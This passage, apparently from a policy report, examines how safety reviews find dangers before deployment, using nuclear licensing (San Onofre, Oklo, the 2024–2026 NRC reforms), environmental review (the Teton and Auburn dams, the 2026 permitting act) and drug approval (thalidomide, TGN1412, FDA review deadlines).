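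The option of going ahead without an amendment may even have affected the design. A later Mitsubishi report said that its engineers had considered changes to reduce the problem but judged the existing design good enough. It listed several drawbacks, including that some changes could make it harder to justify going ahead without an amendment. If this influenced the engineers, the checkpoint did some harm without stopping anything, because the wish to avoid it discouraged an improvement. The lead time achieved almost nothing, since people learned of the danger only once the equipment was in use. Operators shut the reactor down soon after they detected the leak, and very little radioactivity escaped. Edison never restarted either unit and retired both in 2013.

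Oklo applied in March 2020 for a licence to build and run a very small reactor in Idaho, after talks with the NRC that began in 2016. The agency denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to supply enough information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant were important to safety. In this case nobody had discovered a fault, and Oklo could apply again.

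After twenty-two months of review, the NRC still had not determined whether Oklo's reactor was safe. It could refuse the application for lack of information because the burden of proof was on Oklo, whereas the patent examiners whom Frakes and Wasserman studied had to approve whatever they could not find a reason to reject. When a plan's danger is hard to see, refusing by default may protect people better than searching longer for flaws. However, a safe reactor with a poor application is also refused.

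Staff at the NRC and its predecessor did not find the decisive problem in any of the four cases by reading the application. Geologists found it at Bodega Bay, the owner found it at Diablo Canyon, and a tube leak revealed it at San Onofre. However, famous cases like these are more likely to involve failures and late surprises. Problems that the staff noticed early and the designer fixed, like the one with Vogtle's shield building, attract little attention. The official power to stop or delay the project was important at Bodega Bay, Diablo Canyon and Oklo, even where others supplied the information.

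### Deadlines and new rules since 2024

The NRC is going through its largest reform in decades. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities in both parties. POWER's *The ADVANCE Act* explains that the law directed the agency to revise its mission so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. The law also cut fees for some applicants, made hiring easier and called for faster processing. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, welcomed it because, he argued, the agency had tried to push nuclear risk close to zero without counting the harm of not building plants.

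Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order enforces these limits by restricting the fees the agency can recover from applicants. A late decision costs the NRC money, but it does not automatically give the applicant a licence. The order also led to more than two dozen new rulemakings, which the agency has to carry out while it reviews reactors.

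The first major change to the reactor regulations under the order became final on 22 October 2026. Developers can now support a commercial application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors they built under the energy or defence department. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that they must still show how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, including in its site and the site's hazards. Guidance on how such applications should work took effect on 23 November, and The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

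This rule could help reviewers find faults as well as save time. A demonstration reactor is a form of staged exposure, and its measurements may reveal a fault that a review of documents would miss. The risk is that NRC reviewers might accept the other department's verdict on a test without questioning the raw data.

From 3 December 2026, new NRC procedures sort contested hearings into standard, focused and expedited tracks. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the hearings must be completed within 18, 12 and six months respectively. A legal analysis in the National Law Review (2026) instead treats 18 and 12 months as the usual length of the NRC's whole review of standard and focused applications. It says the agency expects hearings on those tracks to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and expedited hearings less than six. In either case,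 hearings that used to last for years should now end in about a year.

The more important change may be when hearings start. A hearing used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review. It will now start as soon as practicable after the panel admits a contention, perhaps within weeks. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning that it will no longer be on the critical path. Starting earlier can shorten a project without giving the judges less time to examine an objection.

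Objectors are at a disadvantage because they may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's completed safety evaluation. Each hearing has a target completion date. Anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, which generally requires a significant issue that would probably change the outcome. It would be harder for an outsider to get a hearing on a fault like the one at Diablo Canyon, which came to light at the very end, though the staff could still act on it at any time.

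The advisory committee's role will probably narrow on 1 February 2027. The NRC published the change on 17 November 2026, and it will take effect unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and on the reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires. It would no longer automatically review applications to renew licences or regularly review the agency's safety research. It would need at least seven members, compared with the nine it has had over the past year.

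Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner who supports reform, told a House hearing that the committee had been very valuable when the commission struggled with a technical question and wanted a second opinion. EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform* quotes him as saying that it could still be more efficient. Concentrating on novel questions makes sense if the staff can tell in advance which questions are novel, but the mirror-image drawings at Diablo Canyon would not have looked like a novel question.

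The broadest part of the overhaul was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page package that the agency proposed in July and planned to finalize at the end of the year or in early 2027. The executive order had set a slightly earlier deadline, giving the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to finish its new rules. The package does not change what applicants must do until it is final. A related July proposal would limit the NRC's environmental reviews to effects within its legal powers and let applicants do more of the drafting.

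Most of the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 concerns environmental review in general, but AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* confirms that it also revises nuclear licensing. Freedom Bunker's *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a partisan blog post about the Senate's version, says that senators included four of six nuclear bills from the House. One would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants before the NRC has licensed them, and another would end mandatory hearings that nobody has requested.

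Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, explains that companies would build such enrichment plants at their own risk and that supporters expect this to save more than a year. The NRC could still refuse the licence, but the company would already have spent money on the site, as happened on a smaller scale at Bodega Bay, and a refusal would meet more resistance. The case for dropping uncontested hearings looks stronger. Representative Kim Schrier, a Democrat, said that these hearings had delayed three advanced-reactor applications that nobody opposed, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing*. Dropping the hearings would remove a public occasion for commissioners to question their own staff, though they could still do that without a formal hearing.

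The law may also affect hearings that people do request. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026), which analysed the version of the bill introduced in September, suggested that the bill might lead the NRC to remove environmental objections from its hearings. Objectors would then have to raise them in court.

### Whether the standards have stayed the same

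The NRC tells its critics that it has changed the process but not the safety requirements. In the rule on demonstration data, it wrote that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", and it added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same. It says the same about the hearing rule, which does keep the basic test for admitting an objection. The chairman, Ho Nieh, cites Clinch River and Long Mott as proof that rigorous reviews can keep to a schedule.

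Opponents of the data rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Objecting commenters argued that some military or energy department data may be classified and therefore closed to civilian scrutiny, and that those departments accept different levels of risk. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports concern about the loss of staff, which no rule can fix. More people than usual are leaving the agency, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". He expected interns and fellows to replace them.

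Both sides can be right, because a standard and a detection rate are different things. The regulations may demand exactly the same strength from a cooling pipe as before, while the chance falls that somebody notices a pipe that doesn't meet it. The detection model from the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With the same invented numbers for review, Kemmerer's original schedule of 27 months would give a 44% chance of catching a danger:

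0.6 × (1 − e^−(0.6 × 2.25)) ≈ 44%

If the NRC does the same work in 18 months by assigning more people or cutting idle time, the rate rises to 0.9 per year and the chance stays at 44%. If the staff work at the old pace and stop after 18 months, the chance falls to 36%. If the departure of experienced engineers also lowers the rate to 0.5, the chance falls to 32%. The NRC meets the 18-month deadline in all these cases, so meeting it does not show which one applies.

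Political pressure could have a similar effect. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* recounts that in June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with four years left in his term. A report followed that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs that the energy department had already approved. Stein thinks much of the alarm rests on a misunderstanding. In his account, the NRC has always been subject to several layers of outside control and was never fully independent of the rest of the government. In his view, it needs independence from the industry and enough authority and capacity to do its job. His view of the law is reasonable, but Hanson's dismissal may still make the remaining commissioners more reluctant to refuse a reactor the White House wants.

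None of the three plants has run, so no radiation accident could yet have revealed anything the faster reviews missed. The NRC could find out sooner by having an outside team repeat part of the Clinch River or Kemmerer review and counting what the first reviewers overlooked. It required a similar check of Diablo Canyon's design after 1981. The team could work during construction, so the check would not delay the plants. It would also help the agency prepare for the operating licence reviews, when the designs will be complete. The hearing rules now put most operating licence cases on an 18-month schedule too.

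## Environmental review of infrastructure

The NRC reviews the environmental effects of reactors because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires it. President Nixon signed the act on 1 January 1970. It covers most large projects that the federal government builds, funds or permits, including dams, highways, pipelines and mines on public land. Unlike reactor licensing, NEPA does not require anyone to show that a project is safe.

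### From categorical exclusion to lawsuit

When a company wants to run a pipeline across federal land, the agency that manages the land first checks whether the project belongs to a type it has already judged to have no significant effect on the environment. Minor road repairs often belong to such a type. If the project does too, the agency applies a categorical exclusion and writes little more than a note for the file.

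When the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment. This leads either to a finding of no significant impact, as at Long Mott, or to a full environmental impact statement. Mondaq's *NEPA Reform Under The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* summarises the limits Congress set in 2023. An assessment should generally take no more than one year and 75 pages, and a statement no more than two years and 150 pages, excluding appendices. Since July 2025, developers have been able to pay 125% of the document's expected cost to get an assessment within 180 days or a statement within a year.

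An environmental impact statement starts with a public notice of intent, and the agency asks people what it should study. Its staff or consultants then compare the effects of the project with those of the alternatives, including building nothing. Agencies have traditionally published a draft and answered the public's comments in the final version. An official then signs a record of decision, which explains the choice. Opponents can sue, usually by arguing that the agency overlooked an effect or an alternative.

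None of these steps bars an agency from approving a harmful project. In 1989 the Supreme Court wrote that the act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may report that a reservoir will wipe out a salmon run and then approve the reservoir. The report can still help stop the project, but only if people with other powers act on it, such as state water officials or the members of Congress who vote on the money.

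Reviewers are also more likely to find environmental harms than engineering flaws. Biologists, hydrologists and planners do most of the work on impact statements, and they tend to assume the engineering is sound, so they may describe in detail the valley a dam will flood without checking whether the dam will hold.

### How long the statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, counted 1,276 impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. The average time from the notice of intent to the record of decision was four and a half years. The median was three and a half years, and a quarter took more than six. Reviews seem to have grown longer until the middle of the decade. The National Association of Environmental Professionals found that the average reached about five years in 2016.

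Reviews have become faster since then. The council's January 2025 update put the median time for statements finished in 2024 at a little over two years. Some of the apparent fall may come from differences in measurement, since some counts end with the final statement and others with the decision, which usually comes at least a month later. The deadlines Congress set in 2023 probably helped, but many of these statements were already under way by then. AP's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) cites an unnamed study in which reviews took nearly five years and filled nearly 600 pages. Those figures resemble the official averages for the 2010s and are a poor guide to a statement that starts today.

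Very few projects need an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were impact statements. These were rough estimates, because most agencies did not keep count. The act therefore adds little delay or examination for the great majority of projects, and Congress has exempted some altogether.

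### Whether the delay finds anything

Reformers argue that most of the delay does not uncover any danger. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permits, studied NEPA cases that reached the appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about four in five, but the cases ended about four years after the review on average. During that time the country goes without what the projects would have provided, including power lines for wind and solar farms, which is why some environmental groups also want faster permits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the value of approved and funded projects waiting for permits at more than a trillion dollars, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

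The earlier example of a project that yields 100 or loses 1,000 partly supports the reformers. If only 1% of projects are dangerous instead of 5%, building at once is worth 99 − 10 = 89. Waiting a year, again at a cost of 10, is worth 79 + 10q, where q is the chance of discovering a danger, so even a perfect review would only match the value of building at once.

The answer changes if the possible loss is 10,000. Building at once is then worth −1, and a year of review is worthwhile if q is above 11%. The good reviewers in the earlier example, who had a 27% chance of finding the danger, are well above that threshold. The reformers can therefore be right about most projects but wrong about those with a very large possible loss, such as a dam above a city.

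Opponents reply that reviews improve projects in ways that court statistics don't capture. For example, an agency that expects a lawsuit may move a road away from a spring before anyone sues. Representative Jared Huffman, the leading Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called reviews "a tool to prevent costly, harmful mistakes". Opponents also dispute the cause of the delays. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) studied more than 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service and found that delays often came from staff shortages, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws.

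Both sides could cite a recent case from Washington State. A developer plans to store energy at Goldendale by pumping water between two reservoirs through tunnels, with the lower reservoir on the contaminated site of an old aluminium smelter. The state certified in May 2023 that the project would protect water quality, and an environmental group and the Yakama Nation challenged the certificate. National Law Review's *Washington Court Requires Explicit Leakage Monitoring in CWA § 401 Certification* reports that an appeals court rejected most of their objections in September 2026. The court accepted expert evidence that leaks were unlikely, but it set aside the certificate on one point because it did not explicitly require anyone to monitor and report leaks. The challengers needed more than three years to establish this, and they did so under a water law rather than NEPA, but the lack of a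 monitoring requirement was a real safety gap.

### Auburn and Teton

In the 1970s the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams in the western states, was working on two dams with serious geological problems. One, the Auburn Dam, was to be a thin concrete arch, nearly 700 feet high, on the American River above Sacramento. An arch dam presses much of its load into the canyon walls, so the rock must not shift. The designers believed the old faults in the foothills were inactive.

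On 1 August 1975 an earthquake of about magnitude 5.7 struck near Oroville, less than 50 miles from the Auburn dam site, and broke the ground along one of the foothill faults. Crews had been preparing the site for years but had not started on the concrete arch. Geologists spent the next few years arguing over how far the rock under the planned dam could slip, and their estimates ranged from inches to about three feet. The government gave up the thin arch design around 1980. Supporters later proposed other designs, but Congress refused to pay for them, and nobody has built the dam.

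The Teton Dam in Idaho was an earth dam about 300 feet high, built by the US Bureau of Reclamation. Conservation groups sued in 1971, mainly because the dam would destroy a wild stretch of river, and argued that the environmental impact statement was inadequate. An appeals court ruled in 1974 that the statement was adequate. Meanwhile, US Geological Survey scientists mapping the area had become worried about earthquakes. One of them suggested placing film cameras along the valley to record the flood if the dam failed. Their superiors toned the warning down, and it reached the bureau in the summer of 1973, about six months after the scientists drafted it. Construction had already begun, and the bureau saw no reason to stop.

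Workers then found large open cracks in the rock on one side of the dam. The bureau filled some of them and carried on. It began to fill the reservoir in October 1975 and let the water rise faster than planned the next spring, when the snow melted and the main outlet was still unfinished. On the morning of 5 June 1976 muddy water began to pour from the dam, and it collapsed around noon. Eleven people died.

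An independent panel found that Teton Dam failed because water travelled through the cracked rock and washed away the soil inside the dam, a cause the earthquake warning had not covered. The panel blamed both the geology and the bureau's design decisions. The bureau had known about the cracks for around two years, so more time to notice them would not have helped much. In the detection model, Teton would count as a detected danger.

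No one outside the bureau could stop the Teton dam on safety grounds. The bureau had designed the dam, was building it, and judged for itself whether the cracks mattered. The court could rule on the impact statement but had no reason to inspect the rock.

The same bureau was in charge at Auburn, so the different outcome is harder to attribute to the rules. The Oroville earthquake was public, and outside geologists could press the bureau about it. Teton Dam collapsed ten months after the earthquake, which made the bureau's assurances about the rock at Auburn much less convincing. Auburn had progressed slowly enough that it could still be stopped after both events, but the decision to stop was also partly a response to Teton's collapse.

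### The permitting law of December 2026

The courts' power over these reviews was shrinking before Congress acted. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court reviewed the approval of an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had cancelled the approval because the impact statement did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should give agencies substantial deference on what to include.

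The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, soon wrote the ruling into its procedures. The Corps may still consider the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, but NEPA does not require it to. If the solvent plant from the earlier example needed a Corps permit, the Corps would not have to consider what the battery factories do with the solvent.

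The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act goes further. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. CBS News reports that President Trump signed it two days later. Besides its nuclear provisions, it changes the rules on electricity transmission and on who pays for the power that data centres use.

The act's larger changes come after the environmental review. Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) explains that the act keeps the existing one-year and two-year deadlines for the review itself. Some coverage gives the impression that the act shortens the review. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*, for example, describes the deadlines as a tightening.

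| Step | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | One year (since 2023) | One year |
| Impact statement | Two years (since 2023) | Two years |
| Record of decision after a statement | No general deadline | 45 days |
| Other federal permits after the review | No general deadline | 90 days for agencies that took part in the review, 120 for others |
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Usually six years | 150 days |
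| Usual remedy for a faulty review | The court could cancel the approval | The agency has 180 days to correct the review, and the approval stands |

A missed deadline does not count as an approval, at least in the September 2026 version analysed in National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, but developers can ask a court to enforce the deadlines. Agencies also have fewer people to meet them. KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* reports a Federation of American Scientists estimate that federal permitting staff has fallen by 20% to 30% since the start of 2025. Like the hurried patent examiners, permit officials might respond by approving more.

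One clause in the Senate's permitting bill could make dangers harder to notice. Agencies would not have to consider scientific research published after the notice of intent, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's section-by-section summary, *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026). The rule would prevent opponents from restarting a review with each new paper. But for two years or more, while the project is still being planned and is cheap to change, an agency could ignore new findings, including studies that explain an earthquake like the one at Oroville.

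The act may also affect when people raise objections. To sue, a challenger must generally face direct harm and, if the agency gave the public a chance to comment, have described the problem in a detailed comment. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect opponents to submit more detailed comments earlier. That could help, because a warning is most useful before the design is fixed. However, Greenberg Traurig's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement On Permitting Reform Text* (2026) points out that the September version required agencies to seek comments only at the start, for at most 75 days, and not on a draft statement. As with the new NRC hearings, outsiders might have to object before they could read the finished analysis.

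### Less power to stop a project

The limits on court remedies remove more protection than the deadlines do. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026), a judge who finds that an agency violated NEPA can do little under the enacted law except send the review back. The developer can keep building while the agency corrects the review.

Mint reports that courts can no longer issue injunctions in these cases, but the law firms describe some exceptions. A court can still halt work temporarily if the approval probably breaks some other federal law. It can also block a wetland permit when there is an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment and no other remedy would work. Cox, Castle & Nicholson note that courts rarely stopped projects on NEPA grounds alone even before the act, and they consider the loss of courts' power to cancel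 approvals the bigger change. They expect challengers to rely more on endangered species and public land laws, which keep the old remedies but might not cover a danger to people downstream.

Even a successful lawsuit could therefore come too late. At Teton, the dam collapsed eight months after the reservoir began to fill. If a challenger sued on the last permitted day and won immediately, nearly five months would have passed, and the agency could then take six more to correct its paperwork while the reservoir continued to fill.

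The act also restricts the agencies' own power to stop a project. Its "project certainty" clause generally bars them from revoking, suspending or materially changing permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026, once a project has all its federal approvals. Developers can seek injunctions and damages if an agency interferes.

The abuse Congress had in mind occurred in December 2025, when the Trump administration suspended work on five offshore wind farms for 90 days, citing national security risks. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026) reports that courts let construction resume, but only after weeks of idle crews and expensive litigation. The power to stop a project protects people when officials use it against a danger, but officials who simply dislike wind farms can use it too.

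The clause has exceptions for court orders, violations of law and fraud. CONTRACTOR's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* also lists immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. The September version, which senators later amended, limited this last exception to harm that was "specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate" and that rested on new information the original review had not considered. The agency also had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. Under the enacted law, the agency must still show that an exception applies.

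The clause would not have covered the Auburn or Teton dams, because the federal government was building them itself, but their problems show how the September wording might apply to a private dam. At Auburn, the Oroville earthquake was new information, though a fault beneath a dam years from holding water may not count as urgent. At Teton, the cracks came to light during construction and would probably have counted as new too. But if an earlier review had mentioned the cracks and dismissed them, an official who later decided they were dangerous would have had no new information to cite, so the rule protects less well against mistakes of judgement than against unexpected discoveries.

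The enacted text may leave agencies more power than this suggests. It exempts actions that agencies take under "any applicable law or regulation", so a regulator with its own safety powers could presumably still use them. Cox, Castle & Nicholson report a complaint that this exemption is broad enough for a hostile administration to keep blocking projects much as before. Nobody will know how much power the agencies have kept until courts rule on it.

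### Wilhelmshaven in ten months

Germany went further than the American law and removed part of the review. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build its first terminals for liquefied natural gas. Work began in May at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, and a special law took effect in June. The law let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals when quick approval was needed to prevent a gas shortage. It also cut the time for public objections to a couple of weeks and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court, without automatically halting construction.

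Builders finished the pier in November, and Scholz opened the terminal on 17 December, less than ten months after his announcement. The project needed little new design because the terminal is an existing ship moored at an extended pier in an industrial port, and energy companies had studied the site for years. Most of the safety questions about such ships had therefore come up elsewhere, which made skipping a review less risky than it would be for an untried design.

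The speed had an environmental downside. The ship uses seawater to warm the gas, treats the water with chlorine to keep its pipes clean, and releases it into the sea close to a national park. Environmental groups objected, but the terminal opened with the chlorine system. A second floating terminal nearby, which opened in 2025, cleans its pipes with ultrasound. An ordinary review might have led the operator to use ultrasound at the first terminal, without stopping the project.

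## Drug trials and approval

A drug company has to test a new drug first on cells and animals and then on growing numbers of people, whereas environmental reviewers mostly predict a project's effects from documents. In the United States, the company can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the test results. The same rules apply whether a chemist or an AI designed the molecule.

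*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this combination of compulsory testing and a veto "approval regulation". The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because companies need the results to win approval. It also usually demands more proof than companies would want for themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. Most of the lead time therefore goes into producing evidence, which makes this the strongest form of safety buffer.

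### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Laboratory and animal tests take one to several years. The company uses them to look for toxic effects and choose a first dose for humans. It then sends the results to the FDA and may start human trials 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA can also halt a trial at any later point.

Phase 1 tests basic safety, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients to find a suitable dose and look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups. The company then submits everything to the FDA for review.

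The durations and success rates below are averages for 2011 to 2020 from a 2021 report by the industry group Biotechnology Innovation Organization and two data firms. The numbers of people are typical, and the last column comes from simple arithmetic.

| Stage | Average duration | People who take the drug | Drugs that pass | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
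| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 50 | 52% | 5% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 300 | 29% | 26% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 3,000 | 58% | 95% |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | none | 91% | none |

The total is ten and a half years. About 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, but many of the others fail because they don't work or wouldn't make money, so the success rates do not show how often trials catch a dangerous drug.

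The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per person and n the number of people. If the harm affects one person in 10,000, even phase 3 has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Doctors must also recognise the case. They will probably suspect the drug if a healthy young participant's liver fails, but a heart attack in a 65-year-old would not stand out.

After approval, the FDA can still change a drug's label, demand more trials or take the drug off the market. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one legally required further study. Unlike a dam failure, which hits everyone downstream at once, a drug reaches patients one by one, so discovering a problem late still protects everyone who has not yet taken it.

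The drug approval system depends on conditions that other technologies may not meet. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug is an identifiable product from a known company, that trials are hard to hide, and that regulators know where to look for most harm, such as in the liver. They doubt that the most advanced AI models fit this description. However, a molecule designed by such a model does fit it if someone wants to sell it legally as a medicine.

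### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. On 12 September the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying without a prescription since 1957. Warsh (2018) writes that Merrell's application included glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA treated it as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer. In a memoir quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), Kelsey recalled her supervisors saying there would be "no problems with sleeping pills".

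Under the law at the time, a drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, as Smithsonian Magazine explains. Kelsey objected because there were too few clinical reports, and most were testimonials from doctors instead of proper studies. Because she judged the application incomplete, the 60 days started again each time Merrell resubmitted it. It was only the second application she had handled, so she had no backlog.

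In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published a letter from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Kelsey read it early in 1961 and asked Merrell for more information. The company later claimed it had not known about the problem, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. In May she wrote to Merrell that the burden of proof lay with the applicant and that the company had not been frank about the nerve damage. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that Merrell's representative complained to Kelsey's superior, who backed her. The nerve damage also led her to ask for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus.

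Merrell had no such proof. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, reached the same conclusion. The German manufacturer stopped selling the drug within days, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of affected babies at more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Others got it from doctors to whom Merrell had given some 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials. The FDA had little power to control these trials.

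Kelsey withheld approval because the evidence was weak. She did not discover the birth defects, and nothing in Merrell's file would have revealed them. The decisive evidence arrived fourteen months later from countries where people were already taking the drug. It had been slow to emerge even there. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a Grünenthal employee who took samples home to his pregnant wife in 1956, the year before the launch. Their daughter was born without ears. Nobody was systematically collecting such cases, so for four years doctors learned little from the drug's very widespread use.

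The delay in American approval worked as a buffer because thalidomide was already in use in Europe, where its harm became apparent. If every country had waited, the danger would have stayed hidden until somebody tested the drug in pregnancy. Researchers did this with rabbits in 1962 and produced similar defects. Kelsey's request for fetal data was therefore potentially more useful than the delay, because it could have led to an experiment that exposed the danger before any woman took the drug.

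Later in 1962, Congress ended automatic approval, required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA more control over human trials.

### TGN1412 and the value of exposing few people

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within about 90 minutes the men had headaches, pain and fever, and within a day their organs began to fail. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Two other volunteers received a placebo and stayed well.

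Laboratory tests had not predicted the reaction. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times larger, but researchers later found that in monkeys, the crucial immune cells lack the molecule the antibody attaches to. Tests on human cells, with the antibody loose in liquid, had also missed the reaction. The cells responded strongly when scientists later fixed the antibody to a surface. Running the original tests for another five years would probably not have revealed the danger.

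Staged exposure limited the injuries to six people, but it could have limited them to one. Staff gave the doses about ten minutes apart, so most of the men had received theirs before the first one became ill. A British expert group recommended leaving enough time between the first volunteers to see how each reacts. It also recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on what animals can tolerate.

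A pause is useful only if people act on what they see during it. In January 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, fell ill during a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 and went to hospital in the evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The first man died, and several of the others suffered neurological symptoms. French inspectors criticised the decision to continue dosing before anyone had established what was wrong with the first man.

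The FDA addressed these early trials again in June 2026. One of its three draft guidances concerns the choice of the first human dose (AABB, *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development*, 2026). The agency also proposed a pilot programme in which outside institutions would help companies write and review their plans for first trials (RAPS, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*). Their experience could make these trials safer and quicker to start, but an institution that helped write a plan is not a very independent reviewer of it.

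### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's review catches many problems that trials and companies leave unresolved. Sacks and colleagues (2014) looked at 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them the first time. It later approved nearly half of the rest, with a median delay of 435 days after the first refusal. Common problems in the applications it first refused included uncertainty about the right dose and trials that measured the wrong outcome.

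Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to decide most applications by a fixed date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the usual goals as ten months for a standard review and six for a priority drug. For entirely new drugs, the review period now starts about two months after submission. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

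Approvals tend to cluster just before these deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. In the first version of the study, 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

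The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's records had gaps too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases matter. The agency's economists argued that the corrected data did not support the link. Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012, which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged in *Time Enough for Safety*.

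A separate group, Downing and colleagues (2017), later found a similar pattern among 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly twelve years, 32% of the drugs had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning or FDA safety alert. Drugs approved near a deadline had these events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

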